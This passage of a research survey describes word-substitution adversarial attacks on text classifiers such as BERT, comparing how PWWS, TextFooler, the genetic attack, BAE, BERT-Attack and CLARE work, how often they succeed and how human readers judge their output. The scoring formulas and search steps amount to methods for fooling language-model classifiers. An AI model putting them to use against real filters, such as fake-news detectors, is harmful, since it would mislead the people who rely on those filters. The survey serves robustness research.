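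Chiang and Lee propose four remedies. An attack that uses WordNet should choose synonyms that match the sense of the word it replaces. Researchers should look for sentence encoders whose output changes noticeably when a single word changes the meaning, and Chiang and Lee suggest DiffCSE. Anyone who proposes a new source of candidates should check it in controlled experiments, with human judges or with a count like theirs. Grammar checkers and encoders should be tested on the broken sentences that attacks produce, since otherwise an attack may exploit the weaknesses of its own filter. The first remedy is easy to apply to PWWS but would leave the attack with far fewer candidates. Chiang and Lee consider it possible that attacks using only real synonyms do not exist, and that current classifiers withstand such substitutions. Their study covers only English.

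### Later modifications

Most changes to PWWS have been meant to reduce the number of queries or improve the choice of words. Maheshwary and colleagues call its ranking exhaustive but wasteful, and replace both halves of the score. They take each word's importance from a separate attention model, a network that assigns weights to the words it reads, instead of measuring saliency on the victim. They train this model on a different dataset. To estimate the effect of the synonyms, they group altered sentences that have similar encoder vectors and query only one sentence from each group. Across several attacks and datasets, this reduced the number of queries by 75% on average and the success rate by less than two points. The grouping assumes that sentences with similar vectors affect the victim in similar ways. The method uses the same candidate synonyms as PWWS, so the problem of word senses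 remains.

In *A Modified Word Saliency-Based Adversarial Attack on Text Classification Models*, Waghela, Rakshit and Sen (2024) try to improve the replacement words. They use BERT to find which of PWWS's candidates suit the context, then choose the one that keeps the text's cosine similarity to the original highest. They report that their attack lowers the char-CNN's accuracy on AG's News to 48.97%, compared with 56.20% under PWWS, and replaces 15.74% of the words instead of 18.93%. The comparison is not very convincing because their figures for PWWS are almost identical to those published in 2019, which suggests that they copied them and did not run both attacks on the same classifiers. They also wrongly describe PWWS as choosing its replacements at random.

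Their printed examples do not suggest that the additional checks solved the problem. In a sentence about the actor known as the Rock, the attack replaced "Rock" with "careen", a synonym for the verb "rock" in the sense of sway, and changed "Van Damme" to "vanguard Damme". Chiang and Lee had counted mistakes of this kind and found that the cosine similarity filter could not catch them.

Chiramal and Soh keep the WordNet synonyms but choose which words to replace with LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to variants of the text. They justify this by saying that PWWS needs the victim's gradients, but PWWS uses only the victim's output probabilities. Their main illustration uses 12 variants of one short negative text about a risk of bankruptcy. Eleven fooled a BERT classifier, four fooled a related model called Funnel, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT.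 Because they come from a single source text, these counts are weak evidence of how well the method works in general.

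## TextFooler and the second measurement of its success

TextFooler is a score-based black-box attack that replaces words with others that have similar word vectors. Unlike PWWS, it filters the replacements for grammar and meaning. Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* They wanted altered texts that people would still label correctly, that meant the same as the originals and that read naturally. Their own human ratings suggested that TextFooler mostly achieved this. A year later, Morris and colleagues asked readers more directly about meaning and got much less favourable ratings. When they tightened the filters to match their readers' judgement, the attack seldom succeeded.

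### How the attack works

TextFooler starts by deleting each word in turn to see how much the victim relies on it. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the victim gives to the correct label Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the word's importance is the drop in that probability:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If the deletion flips the label to some other label Z, the attack adds the rise in the probability of Z:

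I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)].

With only two labels, the probabilities add up to 1 and the two brackets are equal, so if deleting a word flips the label, the word's importance is twice the drop in probability. Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being "positive", and 0.40 once "good" is deleted. The drop is 0.50, and because the label has flipped, the importance of "good" is 1.00.

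After discarding function words, the attack takes the most important word and looks up its 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. It keeps those that have the same part of speech and a cosine similarity to the word above a threshold (0.7 in the paper). It then inserts each remaining candidate into the text and rejects it if the new sentence's similarity to the original, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, is too low.

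If any surviving candidates flip the label, TextFooler uses the one among them that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it uses the candidate that lowers the victim's confidence most and goes on to the next word. It therefore chooses only the last replacement by similarity. If it changes three words, the first two replacements are the candidates that passed the filters and lowered the victim's confidence most.

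The released code differs from the paper in several ways, which TextAttack documents in the comments of its own version. The minimum word similarity is 0.5 instead of 0.7, and nouns and verbs may replace each other. The code also mistakenly omits a step in the usual formula for sentence similarity, which divides the angle between two sentence vectors by π. This makes the filter stricter, because a threshold of 0.5 then allows an angle of at most 0.5 radians (a cosine of about 0.88) instead of 90 degrees.

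Even so, the filter allows a text to drift from the original, because it compares each new version only with the version before the latest swap. Two swaps that each turn the vector by 0.5 radians in the same direction leave the text one radian from the original, a cosine of 0.54. This may explain why the finished MR texts have an average similarity of only 0.65 to their originals. The library version also skips the check for texts of fewer than 15 words, which include many single-sentence reviews.

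### Results against BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each of five datasets: MR, IMDB, AG's News, Yelp and a collection of real and fake news articles. The table gives their results against BERT, with success rates calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
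|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |

These rates correspond to three or four changed words in an MR sentence, about 13 in an IMDB review and roughly 100 in a news article. The older networks did worse than BERT on every dataset. On IMDB, the word-CNN's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 0.0% with 3.5% of the words changed, and the LSTM's from 89.8% to 0.3% with 5.1%. On the fake-news set, it was easy to make the classifiers label a real article as fake but much harder to make them label a fake article as real, which is what someone spreading false stories would need.

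The basic result held up in a second implementation. When Morris and colleagues ran their library's version of TextFooler against their own BERT models, the attack succeeded on 88.7% of MR sentences and 79.5% of AG's News items.

To test the word ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced words in random order while changing the same share of words. BERT's accuracy was then 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG's News, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% when the attack used the ranking. The ranking matters much less when an attack may change any number of words, as in the tests of *Searching for a Search Method*. With embedding neighbours as candidates and stricter filters than TextFooler's, the attack there succeeded on 17.6% of MR sentences in random order and 17.0% in deletion order.

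The sentence-encoder filter made a smaller difference. Without it, BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, and the average similarity dropped from 0.65 to 0.58. In one sentence, the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the filter and with "diction" when it didn't. "Affective" is a poor synonym, but "diction" makes no sense there, so the filter did remove some of the worst candidates.

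The examples transferred poorly between models on IMDB. Jin and colleagues took reviews that fooled one model and gave them to the other two, which still labelled between 74.9% and 90.2% of them correctly. The highest figure was for BERT on reviews built against the word-CNN. An attacker who cannot query a review classifier would therefore get little from TextFooler examples made against other models. On SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs for the entailment task, the range was 49.4% to 67.7%. Jin and colleagues add that examples made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best, but their figures support this in only one of the four cases where those examples and another set were tested on the same model.

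### The first human ratings

Jin and colleagues had people rate 100 altered MR sentences and 100 altered SNLI pairs, with two native English speakers completing each task. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the grammar of the MR originals 4.22 and that of the altered sentences 4.01. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of cases. They also judged whether each altered sentence was similar to its original, ambiguous or dissimilar, which the researchers scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average was 0.91. For SNLI, label agreement was 85% and average similarity was 0.86.

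The MR sentences the judges read in this test came from attacks on the LSTM. BERT was harder to fool, and attacks on it changed 16.7% of the words, compared with 14.9% for the LSTM. The texts behind the headline result may therefore be somewhat worse than those the judges read.

The paper describes the attack's typical mistakes. In a sentence about a man who "shows" ransom money to another man, the attack replaced the verb with "testify" because it ignored the sense in which the verb was used. In another example, it changed a description of a man "biking" to say that he "is motorcycle". Some errors affect only certain tasks. Changing "kid" to "girl" rarely matters in a film review, but it matters in an entailment task, because a text about a running kid does not entail that a girl is running.

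### The genetic attack

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the main competing attack at the time. Like TextFooler, it takes candidate replacements from counter-fitted embeddings and needs the victim model's output probabilities, but it searches with a genetic algorithm instead of working through a ranked list of words.

The attack begins with 60 copies of the text and changes one word in each. It picks the word at random, with a preference for words that have many close neighbours. It takes the word's eight nearest neighbours, drops any that are too distant, and keeps the four that best fit the context according to a language model. It then inserts the one that most raises the classifier's probability for the wrong label the attack is targeting.

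That probability is also the copy's "fitness". If the best copy does not yet fool the victim, it passes unchanged into the next generation. The attack fills the rest of that generation with children, each made from two parents drawn at random, with fitter copies more likely to be drawn. A child takes each word from either parent with equal chance, and the attack then changes one more word. The attack fails if no copy fools the victim within 20 generations. Because it recombines partial solutions, it can drop a replacement that looked good early on, which TextFooler cannot do.

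Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews that their LSTM had classified correctly. It succeeded on 97% and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A simple greedy attack using the same word changes succeeded on 52%. The genetic attack succeeded on 70% of the SNLI pairs. In one altered review, "terrible acting" became "horrific acting" and "kids" became "youngsters", and the LSTM's prediction switched from negative to positive.

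Twenty volunteers labelled 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They also rated how similar each altered review was to its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. The paper calls the perceived difference small, although 2.23 is close to the middle of the scale.

Jin and colleagues set their results beside these published figures. On IMDB, TextFooler had a success rate of 99.7% with 5.1% of the words changed, against 97.0% and 14.7% for the genetic attack. On SNLI the success rates were 95.8% and 70.0%. At first sight TextFooler wins on every count, but the two attacks were playing by different rules:

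- The genetic attack could change at most 20% of the words in a review and 25% in an SNLI sentence. TextFooler had no such limit.
- The genetic attack considered eight neighbours per word and TextFooler 50.
- The genetic attack required closer neighbours. It allowed a squared distance of at most 0.5 between word vectors. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, so the limit corresponds to a cosine of 0.75. TextFooler's code allows 0.5.
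- On SNLI the genetic attack had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, whereas any wrong label counted for TextFooler.

The attacks also targeted different models. The gap in changed words is smaller than it looks, because Alzantot and colleagues cut their reviews to 100 words. Their 14.7% is at most about 15 words, while TextFooler's 5.1% of a full 215-word review is 11. *Searching for a Search Method* cites this comparison as an example of testing a new search method under changed constraints.

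### Asking readers about meaning

Morris and colleagues tested the claims of both papers separately. They collected 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset: TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Yelp and MR, and the genetic attack against an LSTM on IMDB. For each example, ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw the original and altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

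TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4, or "agree", that Morris and colleagues had proposed for an acceptable text. TextFooler's average was 3.41 on IMDB, 3.37 on MR and 3.05 on Yelp, all close to "not sure". The workers also disagreed with one another, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer for a given pair.

The researchers checked grammar with LanguageTool and counted an example as faulty if the program found more errors in the altered text than in the original. By this measure, 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's were faulty. Many of the errors were ones people rarely make, such as "can't compares" and "we wanting". Across 3,115 examples from both attacks, errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 in the original texts to 328 in the altered texts. The true share of faulty texts is probably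 higher, since Chiang and Lee later found that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms.

A third test showed workers an MR sentence on its own and asked whether it was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They mistook 43% of TextFooler's sentences for real ones and 19% of the originals for altered ones.

### Why the two sets of ratings disagree

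On MR, Jin's judges gave TextFooler a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1. Morris's judges gave it 3.37 on a scale of 1 to 5, which is about 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The scales are not equivalent, but the gap is too large for the conversion to explain.

Most of the difference probably comes from the question raters were asked. Two sentences that share 17 of their 20 words are similar in an obvious sense, even if one of the other three words reverses the verdict on the film. Morris and colleagues warn that Mechanical Turk's ready-made form, which asks how similar two sentences are, is likely to favour synonym attacks because people respond to the shared words. They asked about the changes instead, and the highlighting directed raters' attention to them.

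Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, also argue that workers judging whether two long texts are similar have little reason to look for the few words that differ. They instead showed workers a short fragment around one changed word and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. TextFooler's swaps averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint.

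Other differences between the tests may have contributed to the gap. Jin's test used two judges per task and three possible answers, Morris's used ten judges and five answers, and the examples came from attacks on different models. Nobody varied the question alone, so its share of the gap is unknown. However, Morris's question did not produce low scores for every altered text, since texts from their stricter attack scored higher.

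### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then looked for filters that would satisfy their readers. They kept TextFooler's search and changed three constraints, calling the result TFAdjusted. (Chiang and Lee's "TextFooler-Adj" is the same attack.)

To set the word threshold, they showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They compared the answers with each pair's cosine similarity and chose a minimum similarity of 0.90. Keeping that value fixed, they generated examples at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had readers rate 100 examples from each threshold. At 0.98, readers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The third change was to reject any replacement that added an error detected by LanguageTool.

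The sentence threshold is not directly comparable with TextFooler's, because different encoders can give the same pair of sentences quite different scores. According to the paper's appendix, the threshold applies to a version of BERT trained to judge sentence similarity, although Morris and colleagues name the Universal Sentence Encoder in the notes to their published code.

Readers rated the new examples 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR. Their accuracy at recognising altered MR sentences fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, and the attack's success rate fell much further. The table compares TextFooler and TFAdjusted as attacks on BERT and shows the effect of removing one of the three constraints from TFAdjusted.

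| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the fall. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even with the sentence threshold and grammar check still in place. The grammar check lowered the attack's success rate by at most two points on any dataset, because the strict word threshold had already excluded most candidates and left few ungrammatical ones to catch. This small effect is therefore not evidence that TextFooler's grammar was good.

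### Separating the search from the constraints

Morris and colleagues used the same library to run the comparison missing from the earlier papers. They combined each attack's search method with each set of constraints and used each combination to attack BERT on 1,000 MR sentences.

| Constraints | TextFooler's search: success | TextFooler's search: queries | Genetic search: success | Genetic search: queries |
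|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 77 | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 27 | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Under equal constraints, the genetic search found more adversarial examples than TextFooler in both comparisons, which reverses the ranking that Jin's comparison implied. It also changed slightly fewer words, but it needed 42 times as many queries under TextFooler's constraints and over 160 times as many under the stricter ones. TextFooler's advantage is that it finds almost as many examples with far fewer queries.

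Changing the constraints moved the success rate by about 80 points, compared with one to four points for changing the search. In a separate test in the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues ran the genetic search with a faster version of the genetic attack's own constraints, which include a language model and a 20% limit on changed words. It succeeded 40.7% of the time against BERT on MR. The same search method can therefore score 12%, about 41% or 95% on the same kind of text.

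The search method matters more when the constraints leave many combinations open, because a better search then has more to find. *Searching for a Search Method* found a gap of only about five points on MR between the deletion order (17.0%) and the genetic search (21.8%) when the candidates were close embedding neighbours. With the larger set of candidates from HowNet, the gap was about 26 points (53.6% and 80.0%).

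The genetic algorithm still used queries inefficiently. Beam search that kept eight texts at each step matched its 21.8% success rate with about a third of the queries, and beat it on HowNet with 81.2%. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidate source, the genetic algorithm used more queries than this beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one.

### Two readings of the drop

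Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the attacks have to preserve meaning and grammar. Their printed examples give some support to this conclusion. They chose ten MR sentences at random and attacked BERT with both versions. TextFooler fooled it on nine. In one of these, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and in another, a film that was "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", which turns a complaint into something close to praise. BERT's change from negative to positive is reasonable after that second edit, so it is doubtful that the example shows an error.

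Hauser and colleagues go further. In their study, workers rated only 24% of TextFooler's swaps in context above 5 out of 7, the value for "somewhat agree". They count an altered text as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words, then the share of valid attacks is roughly

p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

With q at 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two about 6%, and a text with three just over 1%. The total for TextFooler on AG's News and short Yelp reviews was about 4%. The formula assumes that swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true, but argue that the estimate, if anything, overstates the attacks' success.

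An estimate of this kind is weak evidence of how many texts have a valid adversarial example. TextFooler takes the most damaging candidate at nearly every step, so it may pass over a good synonym that would also have worked eventually. Rerunning the search with strict filters, as Morris and colleagues did, is a better test because the attack then has to look for acceptable texts. When the researchers attacked the 9,595 MR training sentences to get material for retraining, TFAdjusted still produced 825 examples, compared with TextFooler's 7,382. One of its attacks only changed "film" to "films" in a sentence telling readers to skip a film and buy its soundtrack, and this reversed BERT's classification.

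The other reading is that the strict thresholds reject acceptable texts along with bad ones. In the sample of ten, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which most readers would accept, but TFAdjusted's attack failed. Hauser and colleagues raise the same objection, even though they believe BERT is robust. A threshold set where the average reader agrees will exclude every good replacement that scores lower, and their workers had approved some of those. Their evidence is clearer for words than for sentences, because they scored sentences with the Universal Sentence Encoder instead of the BERT encoder that Morris's appendix describes. Chiang and Lee's finding that strict word thresholds favour other forms of the same word over true synonyms also supports this reading.

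Neither study measured how many acceptable texts the thresholds reject. TFAdjusted's success rate is best read as a low estimate of how often word swaps that preserve meaning can fool BERT, and TextFooler's as including many swaps that change the meaning.

The choice between them also depends on whether an attack has to preserve the meaning or only the correct label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label the sentiment of original and altered reviews. They gave the official label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts and 88.8% of the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each of the nine attacks in the study received only about 200 of these judgements, so the study could have missed a real drop of a few points. Still, the result agrees with the 92% in Jin's smaller test. Most of TextFooler's altered reviews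 seem to keep their sentiment even where they garble the details, so a classifier that mislabels them has made a mistake.

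## Replacement words from a language model, and how readers judge them

A dictionary gives the same synonyms for a word in every sentence. For "The restaurant service was poor", an attack that looks up "poor" may choose "broke", which is a synonym only when the subject is money. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, use this example to argue for masked language models, which use the surrounding words and could propose "terrible" instead. Two other groups developed attacks based on the same idea, BERT-Attack and CLARE, at about the same time. All three attacks are score-based and black-box, like TextFooler, and differ from it mainly in where the new words come from. In their developers' tests, people generally found texts altered by BAE and CLARE more natural than TextFooler's. In a much larger study, however, readers gave the original label to little more than half of the texts from either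 attack.

### Hidden words and visible words

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, leave the original word in the sentence when they use BERT to generate replacements. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, but if "cat" is left in, BERT's suggestions tend to stay closer to it. This also saves time, because one pass through BERT gives candidates for every position in the text.

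BERT-Attack masks words only to rank them, by measuring how much the target classifier's score for the correct label falls when each word is masked. It then replaces words in that order, up to a fixed share of the text. It rejects candidates that are function words or, in sentiment tasks, antonyms. If BERT splits a rare word into several pieces, the attack combines the candidates for the pieces and keeps the most probable combinations.

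BAE hides a word and takes BERT's 50 most probable words for the gap as candidate replacements. It can also insert a new word to the left or right of an important one. Like BERT-Attack, it filters out function words and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms. It requires a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.8 to the original text, and a replacement must have the same part of speech as the original word. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions, which replace words, insert words, do one or the other at each position, or do both.

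CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced, can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. A merge puts a single gap in place of "cybersecurity chief", for example, and may fill it with "chief" or "consultant". CLARE uses a small version of RoBERTa to fill the gaps. Let x be the original text, x̃ the text with the gap and x̃(z) the text with the word z in the gap. The attack considers only words for which

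p(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃(z)) > ℓ,

where p is RoBERTa's probability for the word, sim is the sentence-encoder similarity, and k and ℓ are fixed thresholds. Neither condition specifically excludes antonyms.

CLARE picks the one of these candidates that most lowers the victim's probability for the correct label. It keeps the most damaging of the three edits at each position and applies them in order of their effect until the label flips. Like PWWS, it measures each edit's effect on the original text.

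### Success rates

Li and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each dataset, with BERT as the victim classifier. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack.

| Dataset | BERT-Attack: success | Words changed | Queries | TextFooler: success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 84.2% | 1.1% | 1,558 | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
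| Yelp | 94.7% | 4.1% | 273 | 93.1% | 12.8% | 743 |
| IMDB | 87.5% | 4.4% | 454 | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| AG's News | 88.7% | 15.4% | 213 | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |

BERT-Attack succeeded only slightly more often than TextFooler, but it changed fewer words and needed at most 60% as many queries. In a fake-news article of average length, it changed about ten words, compared with about 100 for TextFooler.

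BAE's results depended on inserting words. With replacement alone, it was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets. On MR it succeeded on 48% of the sentences and TextFooler on 64%. The insert-only version reached 62%, and the version that did both at each position reached 77%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that replacement did poorly because the classifier started from the same BERT parameters as the model that proposed the words. Their samples for three of the datasets contained only 100 sentences each, so small differences on those datasets mean little.

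On AG's News, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of texts and changed 6.1% of the words. In the same test, BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4% and TextFooler on 56.1%, far below their results in the table above. The altered texts were also closer to their originals than in those results (TextFooler's average similarity was 0.69, compared with 0.57), which suggests that the CLARE comparison used stricter filters.

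Li and colleagues also removed CLARE's filters one at a time. Removing the similarity threshold raised its success rate from 79.1% to 82.4%. Removing the minimum word probability raised it to 95.7% but made the texts much less fluent. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose from 86 to 163.

### Words that fit but change the meaning

Words with opposite meanings often fit equally well in the same place in a sentence. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, "the food was good", BERT may propose replacing "good" with "bad". The new sentence is fluent and differs by one word, but its meaning is reversed. A classifier that labels it negative is right, although an automatic count would record a successful attack.

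An antonym filter can catch a replacement such as "bad", but not every change of meaning. In one of BAE's examples, a "great" server became "decent". In one of CLARE's, a network for delivering "live television" to phones became one for "cable television", which changes what the story reports but not its topic. Chiang and Lee later counted BERT's proposed replacements and found that fewer than one in 30 was a dictionary synonym of the original word.

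Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, tried to correct this by giving BERT both the complete original sentence and the version with the gap. They kept only candidates close to the original word in counter-fitted embeddings. TextFooler changed "a portrait of grace in this world" to "a spitting of grace in this universe", while their attack changed it to "a sketch of beauty in this world". BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 10.7% under their attack, compared with 11.5% under TextFooler, so the better wording did not weaken the attack. They acknowledge that some candidates are still not synonyms.

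The attacks' developers also ran small human checks. For BERT-Attack, three judges labelled 91% of the original IMDB reviews correctly and 85% of the altered ones. On MNLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. Li and colleagues also report "semantic" scores of 4.1 out of 5 for the original reviews and 3.9 for the altered ones. These scores cannot simply measure how closely each text matched its original, because the originals would then have scored 5.

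In the BAE study, three annotators gave the correct sentiment for 90% to 96% of the original texts and 84% to 85% of the texts altered only by replacing words, depending on the dataset. When the attack also inserted words, the annotators found the texts less natural and labelled fewer of them correctly, even though the sentence encoder had scored these versions as closer to the originals. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that encoder scores cannot replace human judges.

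Crowdworkers compared CLARE's and TextFooler's versions of 300 news items. They chose CLARE's version as closer in meaning to the original in 56% of their answers, and TextFooler's in 16%. Because they only compared the two attacks, the result doesn't show whether CLARE's versions kept the original meaning.

### What 378 readers found

These checks used different questions, datasets and panels. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine word-based attacks with a single questionnaire given to 378 adults. The texts were film or business reviews of at most 50 words, and every altered text had fooled a DistilBERT sentiment classifier.

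In the first part, each participant read five original and five altered texts, one at a time, without knowing which were which. They chose a sentiment for each, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a computer had altered it. If they suspected an alteration, they also marked the suspicious words. Later, participants saw four more altered texts, first alone and then next to their originals, and judged whether the changes had preserved the meaning or added grammatical errors.

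Participants correctly labeled 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The difference was statistically significant for the first five attacks in the table. PSO chooses words that share basic units of meaning with the original. FGA and IGA are later versions of the genetic attack, and Kuleshov is another greedy word-replacement attack.

| Attack | Correct label | Called computer-altered | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Added grammar errors |
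|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 | 16.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 | 39.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 | 55.4% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 | 48.0% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 | 34.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 | 50.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 | 43.9% |
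| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 | 47.0% |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – | – |

BAE and CLARE added the fewest grammatical errors and were among the three attacks that aroused the least suspicion, but they preserved meaning worst. This would be expected, since the language model chooses words that fit a gap, and these need not mean the same as the originals. Readers rejected the original label in nearly 45% of their judgements on BAE and CLARE texts, compared with 11% for unaltered texts. Random guessing between the two labels would give 50%. Because there were only two labels, a reader who rejected the original one agreed with the "fooled" classifier, so many of the classifier's supposed errors were probably correct classifications of a changed review.

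BERT-Attack preserved labels better, perhaps because BERT's input included the word being replaced. The study used TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack, which lacks the original attack's antonym filter, so the original might have done even better.

Participants identified 60.33% of all altered texts as computer-altered. They found 45% of the changed words in texts they suspected, and 52% when told how many words had changed. They had already read in the questionnaire that a program had changed some of the texts, so an ordinary reader would probably have noticed less.

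The grammar results are harder to interpret. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people found errors in 38.9% of the altered texts and were more likely to attribute texts with errors to a human. However, the question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", and the researchers appear to have counted "yes" as a report of errors. If so, people found 38.9% of the altered texts correct. That would explain why BERT-Attack has the lowest error rate on this question but the highest when readers could see the originals, and why the reverse is true of CLARE. The second question does not have this problem. When readers saw the originals beside the altered texts, they found added errors in 40.6% of the altered texts.

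The study used the same questions for all nine attacks, so it is good evidence of how they compare on short reviews. The overall 71.86% is less informative about the attacks' usual output, because the researchers chose texts spread evenly by share of changed words, up to 40% for most attacks. They found no correlation between that share and correct labelling, but larger changes made texts less clear and more suspicious. The study covers only successful attacks and one task, so it does not show how often a valid adversarial example exists.

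### People as attackers

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, approached that question by asking people to make the changes. They recruited 43 crowdworkers to attack a RoBERTa classifier that labelled 93.8% of IMDB reviews correctly. Each worker did four tasks, with four reviews per task:

1. Write a film review with a given sentiment.
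2. Write a review that the classifier will mislabel.
3. Change single words in an existing review, with no need to preserve meaning or grammar.
4. Do the same, but preserve both.

In the last two tasks, workers could replace words but not add or delete them. The screen showed the classifier's response to every change and highlighted the words that most affected its prediction.

Workers fooled the classifier with 80% of the reviews they wrote in the second task and 86% of those they altered freely in the third. When they had to preserve meaning and grammar, they succeeded with 48.8% of 170 reviews, although the instructions required at least 15 rounds of changes per review. In a separate test, researchers experienced in language processing did even worse.

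Mozes and colleagues then ran four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews and had other people rate the sentiment and naturalness of all the results. They calculated success rates as a share of all reviews, including any that RoBERTa had already mislabelled. The query counts below cover only successful examples that kept the original sentiment.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Queries | Texts with more grammar errors than the original |
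|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| BAE, replace-only | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 92.4% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 56.5% |
| PSO | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough share of reviews for which each attacker found a change that fooled RoBERTa and kept the sentiment: about 28% for people, 35% for BAE and 92% for TextFooler. The real shares may be somewhat lower, because Mozes and colleagues excluded texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly neutral.

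The workers were told to preserve the meaning, but they got feedback only on the classifier's prediction. This may have encouraged them to let the sentiment change when nothing else worked. Their successful texts that kept the sentiment were not significantly more or less natural than the machines', but there were only about 50 such texts, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

The workers' low query count is also misleading because it leaves out the queries used to calculate the highlighting, which measured the effect of hiding each word. Even so, people made far fewer attempts than the algorithms did. The experiment shows that ordinary people can find some valid word-level attacks, but a more patient attacker might also have succeeded on the other reviews.

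Many of the machine-made reviews kept their sentiment despite poor replacements. One reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" he had ever seen, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". Raters still judged the review very negative because the rest of it made the writer's opinion clear. BAE changed the same word to "liest", a word fragment. The grammar checker found new errors in nearly all of BAE's texts.

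The length of these reviews may partly explain why 82% of BAE's successful attacks on them preserved the sentiment, while readers in Dyrmishi's study correctly labelled only 55.4% of BAE's shorter texts. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because annotators in the BAE paper correctly labelled about 85% of single sentences.

### More recent ratings

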